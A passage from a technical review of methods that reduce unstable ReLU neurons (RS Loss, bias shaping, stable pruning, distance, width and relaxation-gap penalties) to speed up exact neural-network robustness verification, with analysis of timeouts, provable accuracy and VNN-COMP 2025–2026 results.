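| MNIST, 0.3 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 5.84% | 1.02% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4.70% | 1.86% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 26.37% | 2.47% | 38% |

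With build time included, the penalised MNIST networks are 2.4 to 3 times faster to verify. At radius 0.1, the times for all 10,000 test images add up to about 45 hours for the control and 15 hours for the penalised network. Building takes 91% of the penalised network's total, so cutting solving time to zero would raise the overall speedup only from 2.9 to 3.2. The heavier penalty that made solving 65 times faster would therefore save only another 0.4 of the 5.5 seconds per image, and it would lower clean accuracy by a further 0.74 points.

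Build time depends on the verifier as well as the network. MIPVerify gets tight bounds by solving many linear programs, and looser bounds would make building faster but solving slower. In an extreme case, Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds for an MNIST network once for all possible images, instead of separately for each ball. The average build time fell from 3.44 to 1.49 seconds, not counting an hour of initial work, while the average solve time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds. A verifier that found similarly tight bounds faster would bring the total speedup closer to the solve speedup.

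Binarized networks, whose neurons output only 0 or 1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1, can avoid most of the build time. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses the penalised networks as a baseline for them. Its verifier encodes a binarized network without estimating neuron bounds for each image. At radius 0.1, the small binarized MNIST network took 0.016 seconds per image in total, compared with 5.47 seconds for the network trained with RS Loss, but the binarized network's provable accuracy was lower, at 89.29% against 94.33%.

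Timeouts, by contrast, make the solve speedups look smaller than they are. Each timeout counts as 120 seconds, however long the problem would have taken, and most occur in the control networks. At radius 0.1, the control's 287 timeouts contribute 3.4 seconds of its 6.4-second average. If every timed-out problem in both networks had needed 1,200 seconds, the speedup would have been about 36 times instead of 13.

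The true speedup is probably higher than the reported one, but this isn't certain, because the penalised network at radius 0.1 also timed out on five images. If each had taken a day to solve, that network's average would have risen to about 44 seconds, far above the control's measured 6.4. Excluding timeouts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the hardest images from the control's average but few from the penalised network's. With timeouts excluded, the MNIST speedups would be between 3.2 and 7.1. Solve speedups should therefore be reported with the time limit and each network's share of timeouts.

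Part of the penalised network's lower average solve time could come from its extra mistakes. If a network misclassifies an unperturbed image, that image is itself a counterexample, so the solver should need little time to find one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255, the penalised network misclassifies about 60% of unperturbed images, compared with 49% for the control.

### Provable accuracy and actual robustness

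RS Loss can raise provable accuracy without making a network more robust, because it reduces the number of timeouts. The clearest example is CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where provable accuracy nearly tripled, from 7.09% to 20.27%, even though the network was probably less robust. The upper bound on its robust accuracy fell from 33.46% to 22.74%.

The penalty probably made the network less robust, but the control's robustness is too uncertain to be sure. The control's true robust accuracy lies between 7.09% and 31.28%, and the penalised network's between 20.27% and 22.74%. The control's upper bound comes from PGD, which gives a slightly lower bound than the verifier because it found adversarial examples for some images on which the verifier timed out. If most of the control's timeouts were on images that have adversarial examples, the control would be less robust than the penalised network. But PGD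 accuracy fell from 31.28% to 26.78% with the penalty, which suggests that the control is more robust.

At 8/255, the main benefit is therefore greater certainty about the network's robustness. An engineer can get a guarantee for almost three times as many images and knows the network's overall robustness to within 2.5 percentage points instead of 24, but accuracy on ordinary images falls by 10 points.

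The same comparison is more favourable to the penalty on MNIST at radius 0.1. The verifier settled all but 5 of the 10,000 images for the penalised network, so its true robust accuracy is between 94.33% and 94.38%. The control's cannot exceed 94.45%, so the penalty lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points.

At radius 0.3, PGD accuracy rose slightly with the penalty, from 91.64% to 92.05%, but verification showed that the penalised network's true robust accuracy was at most 81.70%. PGD missed adversarial examples for more than 10% of images on this network and at least 7.8% on the control. An unchanged PGD score is therefore weak evidence that a stability penalty has preserved robustness.

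### Larger networks and spare capacity

Xiao and colleagues also used RS Loss to train a larger network with four convolutional layers and two layers of 512 neurons. They verified only the first 1,000 test images because each verification problem took so long to build.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Provable accuracy | Upper bound | Unstable neurons | Solve time | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
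| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.95% | 96.58% | 95.60% | 95.60% | 119.5 | 0.27 s | 156.74 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.21% | 94.19% | 89.10% | 90.40% | 133.0 | 2.93 s | 171.10 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.54% | 93.25% | 59.60% | 83.70% | 251.2 | 37.45 s | 166.39 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 61.41% | 50.61% | 41.40% | 51.00% | 196.7 | 29.88 s | 335.97 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.81% | 28.69% | 19.80% | 25.20% | 246.5 | 20.14 s | 401.72 s |

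At radius 0.1 on MNIST, the larger network was more accurate than the small one, and the verifier reached a definite answer for every image. Solving took only 0.27 seconds per image, although the larger network has ten times as many ReLUs. Including build time, however, each image took 157 seconds, compared with 5.5 for the small network. Verifying the full test set on the larger network would therefore take 18 days of computing.

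At radius 0.3, the larger network did better against PGD than the small one, but its provable accuracy was much lower, at 59.60% compared with 80.68%, because the verifier timed out on 24% of the images. Even with the penalty, it had 251 unstable neurons, two and a half times as many as the small network. These percentages come from only 1,000 images, so their sampling error is up to about 3 points either way. The drop at 0.3 is far larger than that, but the differences at 0.2 and 8/255 are less than a point and could be due to chance.

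These results show that networks of this size can be verified, but not how much RS Loss sped up verification, because the published times include no large network trained without the penalty. The only comparison of large networks with and without the penalty uses interval bounds on MNIST at radius 0.1, where the penalty reduced the number of neurons labelled unstable from 835.8 to 150.3.

Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that networks can lose so many unstable neurons with little drop in accuracy because most networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more capacity than their task needs. They note similarities to model compression, which shrinks networks while trying to preserve accuracy.

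If spare capacity limits the accuracy loss, larger networks should lose less. The MNIST results at radius 0.1 fit this, since the larger network lost 0.09 percentage points and the small one lost 0.26. Serra and colleagues showed more directly that MNIST networks can contain redundant neurons. In sufficiently large networks trained with an ℓ₁ penalty, they removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections without changing the output for any valid image. The networks trained with the penalty were as accurate as those trained without it.

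Limited capacity could also explain the accuracy losses on CIFAR-10, because a small network that classifies only 51–65% of images correctly has little to spare. But the penalty weights there were 8 to 20 times higher than on MNIST, and the task differs in other ways, so comparing the two datasets cannot isolate the effect of capacity. A better test would be to train networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10, reduce each to the same share of unstable neurons, and compare how much accuracy they lose.

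Redundancy in the sense of Serra and colleagues also differs from the instability that RS Loss removes. A neuron that stays on for every valid image is linear on all of them, so a compressed network can do without it. But the network may need a neuron that is stable only within each small ball, because that neuron can still help tell images apart. Stability training can therefore preserve accuracy even in a network with few redundant neurons, and its success on MNIST does not by itself show that the network was too large.

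### Choosing the penalty weight

In their line search on MNIST, Xiao and colleagues chose weights for RS Loss that kept clean accuracy within 0.5 points of the control. They clearly used a different standard for CIFAR-10, where the chosen weights lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 and 10.2 points.

Provable accuracy is a more direct criterion, and it need not rise steadily with the penalty. A small penalty raises it by letting the verifier prove robustness for images that would otherwise time out. Once few timeouts remain, a larger penalty can add few proofs and can make the network less accurate and less robust. On MNIST at radius 0.1, only 0.05% of images timed out at the chosen weight. Making this network easier to verify could therefore raise its provable accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, so a heavier penalty would be worthwhile only for the time it saves.

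The best weight also depends on the verifier's time limit, because with more time the verifier can settle more images even without the penalty. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 120 seconds, the penalised network's provable accuracy was 0.4 points higher than the control's. But the verifier left 4.7% of images unsettled for the control and 1.9% for the penalised network, so the control could have overtaken it with more time.

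At 8/255, the network trained on naive interval bounds kept 46.19% clean accuracy, compared with 40.45% for the network in the main comparison. Its provable accuracy was only 1.4 points lower, at 18.90%, and its upper bound was higher, at 26.07%. It took longer to solve (33.63 seconds instead of 22.33) but less time to build (23.66 seconds instead of 38.84), for a total of 57 seconds instead of 61. Few users would give up almost 6 points of clean accuracy and wait slightly longer to gain 1.4 points of provable accuracy. A finer search over penalty weights might have found a similar compromise with the improved bounds.

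Penalty weights from another paper are a poor starting point, even after converting between a sum over neurons and a mean. Tsay tried RS Loss as a mean, with weights of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, on regression networks that approximate two-dimensional functions. The average test error stayed between 0.93 and 1.10 times that of the unpenalised networks across these weights and three network depths. With a penalty on the distance from zero to the nearer bound, raising the weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the error of the deepest networks from 0.80 to 6.47 times the baseline.

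Tsay attributes RS Loss's poorer results to a weaker gradient. This is plausible because RS Loss has almost no gradient when bounds are wide, and the bounds in that study cover the function's whole input range instead of a small ball. But the flat error also suggests that the search stopped before the weight was large enough for RS Loss to trade accuracy for stability. At a weight of 0.01, the mean penalty can change the training loss by at most 0.02, whereas it can change the loss by more than 1 in Xiao and colleagues' MNIST setting at radius 0.1. These figures are not directly comparable because the two studies use different training losses, but they show why a search should continue until accuracy begins to fall.

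Each penalty weight tried in the search requires a complete training run. On Tsay's small networks, RS Loss made training 1.5 to 2.4 times as long. Starting the penalty late, as on CIFAR-10, reduces the computation needed for the search because runs with different weights can share the first 80% of training.

Xiao and colleagues chose the ℓ₁ weight by its effect on test accuracy, which makes the reported test accuracy slightly optimistic. The bias is probably small, since there were only a few candidate values and 10,000 test images, but the accuracy losses on MNIST are also small. Choosing the weight on separate validation images would avoid this bias.

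## Stability training tested with later branch-and-bound verifiers

Xiao and colleagues measured all their speedups with one verifier, MIPVerify, which passes each problem to a general-purpose MILP solver. Later verifiers compute bounds much faster and solve many problems without splitting any neuron, so a stability penalty might help them little. Xu, Mozumder and colleagues tested this in 2024 with three of the best branch-and-bound verifiers then available. RS Loss still helped. On one MNIST network, it made verification 14 times faster with no loss of clean accuracy. But the networks were small and trained without adversarial examples, and each verifier ran on a single processor core.

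The study compares RS Loss with two new ways of making neurons stable, bias shaping and stable pruning. Xu and colleagues paired each of the three methods with six ways of estimating neuron bounds, giving 18 combinations.

### Bias shaping

A neuron's bias is a constant in its pre-activation, so raising the bias by 0.2 raises both bounds by 0.2. Bias shaping uses this directly. It adds nothing to the training loss, but interrupts training every few batches to edit the biases:

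1. Estimate a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron, and find the unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u.
2. Rank these neurons by their distance from stability, which is the smaller of |l| and u.
3. Select a small percentage of them, starting with the nearest.
4. If u is smaller, lower the neuron's bias by u, which makes the neuron stably inactive. If |l| is smaller, raise the bias by |l|, which makes it stably active.

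For example, a neuron with range [−0.2, 2.2] needs an increase of 0.2, which moves its range to [0, 2.4]. Its output rises by at most 0.2 on any input, so the network's function changes only slightly. Ordinary training then resumes, and the other weights can compensate.

Bias shaping avoids both weaknesses of RS Loss. It needs no gradient, so it works on wide ranges where the gradient of RS Loss vanishes. It also doesn't reward shrinking a range that still crosses zero.

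However, a neuron has the same bias for every image, so a shift that stabilises it around one image can destabilise it around another. At radius 0.1, the earlier neuron z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 has range [−0.1, 0.3] around (0.5, 0.5), and raising its bias by 0.1 makes it stably active there. Around (0.2, 0.55), the neuron is stably inactive before the shift, with range [−0.45, −0.05], but unstable after it, with range [−0.35, 0.05].

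### Stable pruning

Stable pruning adapts DropNet, a compression method that repeatedly deletes a small percentage of a network's least important neurons and continues training. Xu and colleagues select neurons by stability instead of importance. If a neuron's upper bound is below zero, it outputs zero on every input considered, so deleting it changes nothing. The method then ranks the unstable neurons by their upper bounds and deletes those with bounds closest to zero by setting their weights and biases to zero. A neuron with range [−3, 0.1] never outputs more than 0.1, so deleting it has little effect on the network.

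Neurons that are almost always on are poor candidates, because deleting one removes a large signal. Xiao and colleagues had instead replaced such neurons' ReLUs with the identity. Xu and colleagues avoid this because networks that mix ReLUs with linear units need special handling in verifiers. (Their introductory example departs from their own rule. It deletes a neuron with range [−0.2, 2.2] because the lower bound is close to zero, although the formal algorithm would rank that neuron by its upper bound, 2.2.)

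Both new methods start with the neurons that are easiest to stabilise. These neurons also tend to have small triangle relaxations, so a verifier can often relax them with little loss of precision instead of splitting them. The number of unstable neurons may therefore fall faster than the difficulty of verification.

### Finding problems that require a search

Xu and colleagues first examined the benchmarks of the 2022 VNN-COMP competition. Existing verifiers could solve 1,156 of the 1,288 problems, almost 90%, within 30 seconds. In nearly all of these, a coarse relaxation proved the property or an attack found a counterexample. Such problems can't show whether stable neurons speed up branch and bound, because the verifier hardly needs to branch.

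They therefore took three network layouts from the competition and wrote new problems for them. Two are MNIST classifiers with two and six hidden layers of 256 neurons. The third is a CIFAR-10 classifier with two convolutional layers, a layer of 250 neurons, and more than 11,000 ReLUs in total.

The slow problems are those with intermediate perturbation radii. At a very small radius, quick bounds prove almost every image robust, and at a very large one, an attack quickly finds a counterexample. In a preliminary test with 50 images, Xu and colleagues looked for the radius at which proofs and counterexamples were equally common. For MN-BaB on the two-layer network, this was 0.018. They then chose five radii around this balance point for the verifier that solved the most problems, using 0.012 to 0.020 for MNIST and 0.0018 to 0.0026 for CIFAR-10.

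Ten images at five radii gave 50 problems for each kind of training. Xu and colleagues trained every network with five random seeds and averaged the results. They used three verifiers:

- alpha-beta-CROWN;
- MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier that starts from relaxed bounds;
- nnenum, which follows sets of possible values through the network and splits them at unstable neurons when its approximation is too coarse.

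Each run had 300 seconds, 8 GB of memory and one processor core.

### More stable neurons

Xu and colleagues modified a fourth verifier, NeuralSAT, to record how many stable neurons it found. The table gives the best result for each network among the combinations that did not reduce clean accuracy. The last column converts percentage points into approximate numbers of neurons.

| Network | Best combination | Gain in stable neurons | Neurons |
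|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | RS Loss with naive intervals | 26 points | 130 of 512 |
| MNIST, six layers | RS Loss with symbolic intervals | 55 points | 840 of 1,536 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Stable pruning | 1 point | 110 or more of over 11,000 |

Most neurons in the CIFAR-10 network were already stable, as expected at such small radii, so the percentage of stable neurons could not rise much. But one percentage point of this network is about as many neurons as the 26 points gained on the two-layer MNIST network, so the small percentage gain alone doesn't explain why verification improved less on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that stable pruning removed neurons that the verifiers would rarely have split.

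RS Loss may also have been too weak on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues tuned their two new methods but fixed the weight of RS Loss at 0.0001, a value taken from the original paper. In that paper, Xiao and colleagues used 0.0001 on MNIST and weights 10 to 20 times higher on CIFAR-10.

Allowing accuracy to fall by just over one percentage point let bias shaping stabilise another 7 percentage points of the neurons in the two-layer network.

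### More problems solved, and faster

The three verifiers benefited in different ways. MN-BaB does not support the CIFAR-10 network, and it solved all 50 problems on both MNIST networks even without stability training, so the training could only make it faster. On the two-layer network, RS Loss with naive intervals made MN-BaB 14 times faster without reducing accuracy. Other combinations made it more than 30 times faster but reduced accuracy by about one point. Xiao and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with a heavier penalty and MIPVerify.

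Many problems timed out with alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum, and stability training let these verifiers solve more. The largest gain was a factor of 5.92, which RS Loss achieved without reducing accuracy. With only 50 problems, the verifier can have solved at most 8 on average before stability training, which partly explains the large factor. In another case, bias shaping let alpha-beta-CROWN solve 1.67 times as many problems on the two-layer network but reduced accuracy by one point.

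Nnenum became up to 5 times faster on the six-layer network, and alpha-beta-CROWN sped up less on CIFAR-10. These speedups are harder to interpret than MN-BaB's because Xu and colleagues measured time only on solved problems. If stability training lets a verifier solve a hard problem in 250 seconds instead of timing out, that problem now counts toward the average time and can raise it, even though the verifier has improved. MN-BaB's 14-fold speedup on the two-layer network is the clearest evidence in the study, because MN-BaB solved every problem on the ordinary version of that network and its baseline therefore left out no timeouts.

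Each of these figures is also the best result from many combinations. RS Loss generally did best when accuracy had to stay the same, but the best estimator varied with the verifier and the network. An engineer who picks one combination in advance would probably see a smaller gain.

Optimised linear bounds made training with RS Loss more than five times slower, but tighter estimators did not give the best results. Bias shaping and stable pruning slowed training much less with the same estimator, probably because they call it only once every 5 to 50 batches and never differentiate the bounds.

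Slow training would be acceptable if it made verification much faster. Across the study, training took about 92 minutes per run and verification about 104 seconds per image. Verifying 10,000 test images would therefore take about 289 hours, far longer than training even if training took five times as long. The stronger objection to the tightest estimator is not its training time but that naive and symbolic intervals worked better.

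### Limits of the study

The baseline used ordinary training with a standard optimiser for 20 epochs, without adversarial training, an ℓ₁ penalty or weight pruning. In the original MNIST experiments at radius 0.1, the ℓ₁ penalty and pruning removed far more unstable neurons than RS Loss did. The 2024 results therefore measure the effect of RS Loss on an ordinary network, and the gain could be smaller on a network that already has narrow pre-activation ranges.

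Ordinary networks are also fragile, so proofs and counterexamples balance at very small radii. The MNIST radii are between an eighth and a fifth of 0.1, the smallest radius that Xiao and colleagues used. The CIFAR-10 radii are at most a third of 2/255. A proof at radius 0.02 gives little protection against the attacks that usually motivate verification on MNIST.

"Without loss of accuracy" refers only to clean accuracy. A problem counts as solved whether the verifier proves robustness or finds a counterexample, so a training method could raise the total by making the network easier to attack, or by making it more robust so that quick bounds suffice. In both cases, the radii that were hard for the ordinary network would be easier for the stabilised one, even if branch and bound were no faster. Separate totals for proofs and counterexamples would help distinguish the two.

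Xu and colleagues may also have verified each network only at the radius it was trained for. The 36,450 verification runs amount to 30 for each of the 1,215 training runs, or ten images with three verifiers. Fifty problems per network would have required 150 runs per network. If they trained separately for each radius, the results describe the most favourable case, because stability depends on the radius.

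Running on one processor core put alpha-beta-CROWN at a particular disadvantage. Duong and colleagues note that it had finished first in the competition and MN-BaB second, but in these tests MN-BaB solved every MNIST problem and alpha-beta-CROWN did not. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). With a GPU, it would probably have solved more problems on the ordinary networks, leaving fewer for stability training to add.

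A GPU would not necessarily make stable neurons less valuable, though. In the worst case, each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so processing 30,000 cases at once offsets only about 15 unstable neurons. RS Loss stabilised about 130 neurons on the two-layer network. Real searches involve far fewer cases than the worst case, so only an experiment could show how much of the speedup would remain on a GPU.

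### Branch-and-bound verifiers in 2025 and 2026

By the two most recent competitions, verifiers had moved far from the conditions of the 2024 study. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN won, NeuralSAT came second and nnenum came sixth of seven. The organisers let each team choose between machines of equal cost, including one with 32 processor cores and a 24 GB GPU and another with 64 cores and no GPU. PyRAT came third in 2025 without a GPU, but the top eight tools in 2026 all used one.

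Of the three verifiers in the 2024 study, only alpha-beta-CROWN is still state of the art. It won again in 2026, scoring 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. The newcomer Vibecheck came second with 2,279, and PyRAT third with 1,814. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck combines most of the field's established techniques with a GPU-based search. Nnenum, which ran without a GPU and entered about half the benchmarks, came eleventh of 13. MN-BaB did not compete in either year.

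Much of the progress comes from computing bounds without a general-purpose solver. In Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues added to alpha-beta-CROWN for the 2025 competition, one round of tightening bounds took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. The solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy. On problems about the stability of neural controllers, the alpha-beta-CROWN team reports that Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of cases and the running time by more than half each.

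Faster bound computation could increase the benefit of stability training, because it would remove most of the fixed time spent computing bounds, which limited the overall speedup with MIPVerify. But tighter bounds during the search also make more neurons stable without stability training, which could reduce its benefit.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The 2026 results show that a network's parameter count is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The table compares the share of problems solved by alpha-beta-CROWN with the share solved by SuperSimple, which never branches.

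| Benchmark | Parameters, largest network | Inputs, up to | Problems | alpha-beta-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 49.5% |
| ReluSplitter | 625,000 | 3,000 | 120 | 100% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 0% |

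Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties for the image classifier VGG16, but some of these allow only a single pixel to change, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes per problem. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are less than a thirtieth of VGG16's size, yet more of their problems remained unsolved. The designers of those problems had removed every one that quick bounds could prove, and set a limit of 100 seconds. The results show that exact verifiers can prove some properties of networks with over a hundred million parameters, but not that they could measure such a network's provable accuracy on a whole test set.

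Over the whole main track, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. SuperSimple solved 46%, although it returned results on only 17 of the 24 benchmarks, so nearly half of the problems required no branching. An average over the competition would therefore understate the benefit of stable neurons, as Xu and colleagues warned about the 2022 benchmarks.

ReluSplitter is the benchmark most relevant to stability, because Li and Nguyen generated its networks by adding unstable neurons to existing networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, while NeuralSAT solved 90% and PyRAT 78%. Having fewer unstable neurons could only have saved the top two verifiers time on these problems, but it might also have helped weaker verifiers, or verifiers with tighter time limits, solve more of them.

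The competition also tests whether verifiers give correct answers. One benchmark contains hidden counterexamples that attacks rarely find, and alpha-beta-CROWN made its only error of the competition on it. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples in the main track, while Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to produce a proof that another program can check.

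### Stability penalties at the current scale

No published experiment appears to have tested a stability penalty on networks like those in the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or VGG16 benchmarks. Xu and colleagues list large, real-world networks first among their plans for future work. Liu and colleagues, who train neurons to behave consistently around each image, used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tsay tested penalties on small regression networks in 2026. None of the benchmark descriptions in the 2026 competition report mentions a stability penalty. The closest case is a simplified YOLO object detector, trained adversarially with an ℓ₁ penalty. These are the first two measures in the recipe of Xiao and colleagues, but the detector's training did not include their RS Loss. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 66 of the detector's 72 properties.

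Depth is probably the main technical obstacle. The CIFAR-100 networks have 17 or 19 convolutional layers, so naive intervals could become too wide for RS Loss to affect the later layers. Tighter linear bounds would help, but they already made RS Loss too slow for the CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers. Bias shaping and stable pruning could use sampled values instead of bounds, but they would miss some unstable neurons.

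A more practical test would use networks that are moderately large but still slow to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, trained on a loss computed from worst-case bounds. Alpha-beta-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, and the timeout rate varied widely between networks. The table shows the two networks for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255.

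| Network | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network has lower provable accuracy, but it isn't necessarily less robust. Depending on how many of the images that timed out are robust, its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, compared with between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network. Retraining both networks with a stability penalty would show whether the penalty can reduce these timeouts for a current GPU-based verifier without lowering accuracy.

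## Other penalties that reduce unstable neurons

Later penalties each fix a different weakness of RS Loss. NRS Loss handles batch normalisation, three penalties from Tsay keep a useful gradient on neurons with wide ranges, and neuron behaviour consistency does not use bounds.

### NRS Loss

Li, Chen and colleagues call their variant of RS Loss for networks with batch normalisation Normalised RS Loss, or NRS Loss. It stops training from lowering the penalty merely by reducing the learned scale γ:

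−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²)

Dividing by γ² leaves the sign of l·u unchanged, so the penalty still distinguishes stable neurons from unstable ones. Li, Chen and colleagues describe l/γ and u/γ as the bounds before batch normalisation. Strictly, both quotients still include the layer's learned shift, which must stay because it helps determine where the neuron switches.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested the penalty together with pruning, repeatedly removing a network's smallest weights and retraining it. They verified CIFAR-10 networks with Beta-CROWN, a forerunner of alpha-beta-CROWN, on 200 images with a limit of 300 seconds each. With certified training at a radius of 2/255, pruning alone gave 50.1% provable accuracy. Adding RS Loss lowered this to 46.3%, and adding NRS Loss instead raised it to 51.2%. At 8/255 the corresponding figures were 29.8%, 28.0% and 31.5%. These are averages over five random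 seeds, but one percentage point is only two images, and each figure comes from the pruning stage that scored best on the same images.

### Distance to stability and bound width

NRS Loss still uses tanh, so its gradient still vanishes on wide ranges. Tsay's distance-to-stability penalty avoids this by averaging a piecewise-linear quantity over the hidden neurons:

min(max(−l, 0), max(u, 0))

One penalty equals the distance from zero to the nearer bound for an unstable neuron, and zero for a stable one. Bias shaping also uses this distance to choose neurons. Tsay's bound-width penalty is even simpler. It is the average of u − l, the difference between a neuron's upper and lower bounds.

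The table lists each penalty's slope with respect to l, then u, for one neuron and before averaging. When l and u are equally far from zero, any split of the distance penalty's slope between them is valid, and the table uses an even split.

| Bounds (l, u) | RS Loss | Distance to stability | Bound width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −0.004, −0.001 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| (−0.01, 0.01) | −0.004, 0.004 | −0.5, 0.5 | −1, 1 |
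| (−0.5, 2) | −2, 0.5 | −1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| (−4, 4) | −1.5 × 10⁻¹², 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | −0.5, 0.5 | −1, 1 |

At (−4, 4), the distance penalty has a slope of 1, so moving either bound 0.1 towards zero lowers the penalty by 0.1. The slope of RS Loss there is about a trillionth as large. At (−0.01, 0.01), the distance penalty still has a slope of 1, but the slope of RS Loss is close to zero, even though the neuron still needs a binary variable.

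The distance penalty has zero gradient once a neuron is stable, so it leaves neurons at the edge of stability, where a slightly larger perturbation radius could make them unstable again. The width penalty keeps narrowing the bounds of stable neurons, which tightens the bounds in the next layer but restricts neurons that no longer need a binary variable. It also treats [−2, 2] and [−0.1, 3.9] alike, although the second range is much closer to stability and has a much smaller triangle relaxation.

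As with RS Loss, rescaling a network's weights can lower both penalties without making any neuron stable. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* tested this kind of rescaling on 360 trained networks, minimising the sum of each network's absolute weights and biases. This narrowed the neurons' ranges to 39% of their original width on average but made no neuron stable. It shortened solving time by only 6% on the problems that the solver finished both before and after rescaling. A low value of either penalty is therefore as unreliable a sign of progress as a low RS Loss.

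### The relaxation-gap penalty

The third penalty measures how loose the relaxation is at the network's output, where rescaling has no effect. For a training input x, a linear program finds the lowest output that the relaxed constraints allow with the input fixed at x. The relaxation gap is the network's true output minus that value, and it is zero if the relaxation is exact at x.

The earlier two-neuron example, with margin 2.5 − y₁ − y₂ and inputs in [−1, 1], shows how the gap varies. At the input (0, 0), the true margin is 2.5 and the relaxation allows a margin as low as 0.5, so the gap is 2. At (1, 0), the true margin is 0.5 and the relaxation allows −0.5, so the gap is 1. Only the gap at (1, 0) matters for the proof, because the relaxed margin is lowest at inputs such as this one. Penalizing the average gap over training inputs can therefore reduce gaps that don't affect the proof. Tsay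 acknowledges that reducing the gap at individual points need not tighten the bound over the whole domain.

Tsay holds every neuron's bounds constant when differentiating the gap, so the gradient omits how a change in the weights would move those bounds and thus tighten or loosen the relaxation. Adding the width penalty roughly compensates for this, since narrower bounds generally give a tighter relaxation. However, the penalty treats all neurons equally, whereas the true derivative would give more importance to those that affect the output most.

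### Solve times for embedded networks

Tsay tested the penalties on small networks trained to approximate standard test functions of two variables. Each trained network was embedded in a MILP, and the solver Gurobi searched for the input with the lowest predicted value, using eight processor cores and up to 1,800 seconds per run. The MILP has the same form as in robustness verification, but the inputs range over the function's whole domain instead of a small ball around one image.

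The table shows results for the hardest two-variable function, Ackley's function, which has many local minima. The networks have five hidden layers of 25 neurons each. The table gives test error and training time as multiples of the unpenalised network's, averaged over three functions.

| Penalty | Weight | Unstable neurons (of 125) | Solve time | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
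| None | – | 125.0 | over 1,800 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RS Loss | 0.0001 | 124.5 | over 1,800 s | 1.01 | 2.19 |
| | 0.001 | 122.1 | over 1,800 s | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| | 0.01 | 120.3 | over 1,800 s | 0.95 | 1.83 |
| Distance to stability | 0.0001 | 101.2 | 492 s | 0.80 | 3.01 |
| | 0.001 | 83.3 | 36 s | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Bound width | 0.0001 | 99.3 | 470 s | 0.78 | 2.45 |
| | 0.001 | 66.5 | 2.5 s | 1.75 | 1.70 |
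| Relaxation gap | 0.0001 | 125.0 | 592 s | 0.90 | 10.92 |
| | 0.001 | 125.0 | 74 s | 2.17 | 9.74 |
| Width and gap | 0.0001 | 99.8 | 2.5 s | 0.89 | 10.28 |
| | 0.001 | 64.2 | 0.2 s | 3.75 | 7.28 |

At the lowest weight, all the new penalties made the problem solvable within the time limit and lowered the test error. The distance and width penalties stabilised about a fifth of the neurons. Higher weights made solving even faster but raised the test error.

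The number of unstable neurons explains only part of the speedup. At a weight of 0.0001, the width penalty left about 99 unstable neurons with or without the gap penalty, but adding the gap penalty cut the solve time from 470 seconds to 2.5. The gap penalty alone did not stabilise any neurons, and solving took 592 seconds because the solver still had to branch on many binary variables. Penalising only the number of unstable neurons therefore misses a large possible speedup, at least for small networks where solving linear programs during training is practical.

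Tsay also embedded networks in the problem of choosing which of 50 facilities to open before customer demand is known. The network predicts the spread of later costs. With five layers of 25 neurons and no penalty, solving took 702 seconds. The width penalty at a weight of 0.01 reduced the time to 0.19 seconds and the number of unstable neurons from 125 to 19. The distance penalty left 30 unstable neurons, and solving took 0.34 seconds. Both penalties reduced the prediction error from 0.0306 to 0.0286.

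Much of that speedup came from making up for unnecessary layers. An unpenalised two-layer network had about the same error (3.03) as the unpenalised five-layer network and was solved about 300 times faster, in 2.3 seconds. With the width penalty, the five-layer network was solved 12 times faster still and had a slightly lower error.

Stabilising neurons overlaps with choosing a smaller network because a neuron that is stable over the whole domain does not need its ReLU. Neurons in an image classifier only have to be stable on small balls around inputs, so the accuracy that Tsay's networks lost at higher penalty weights does not predict how much a classifier would lose from the same penalty.

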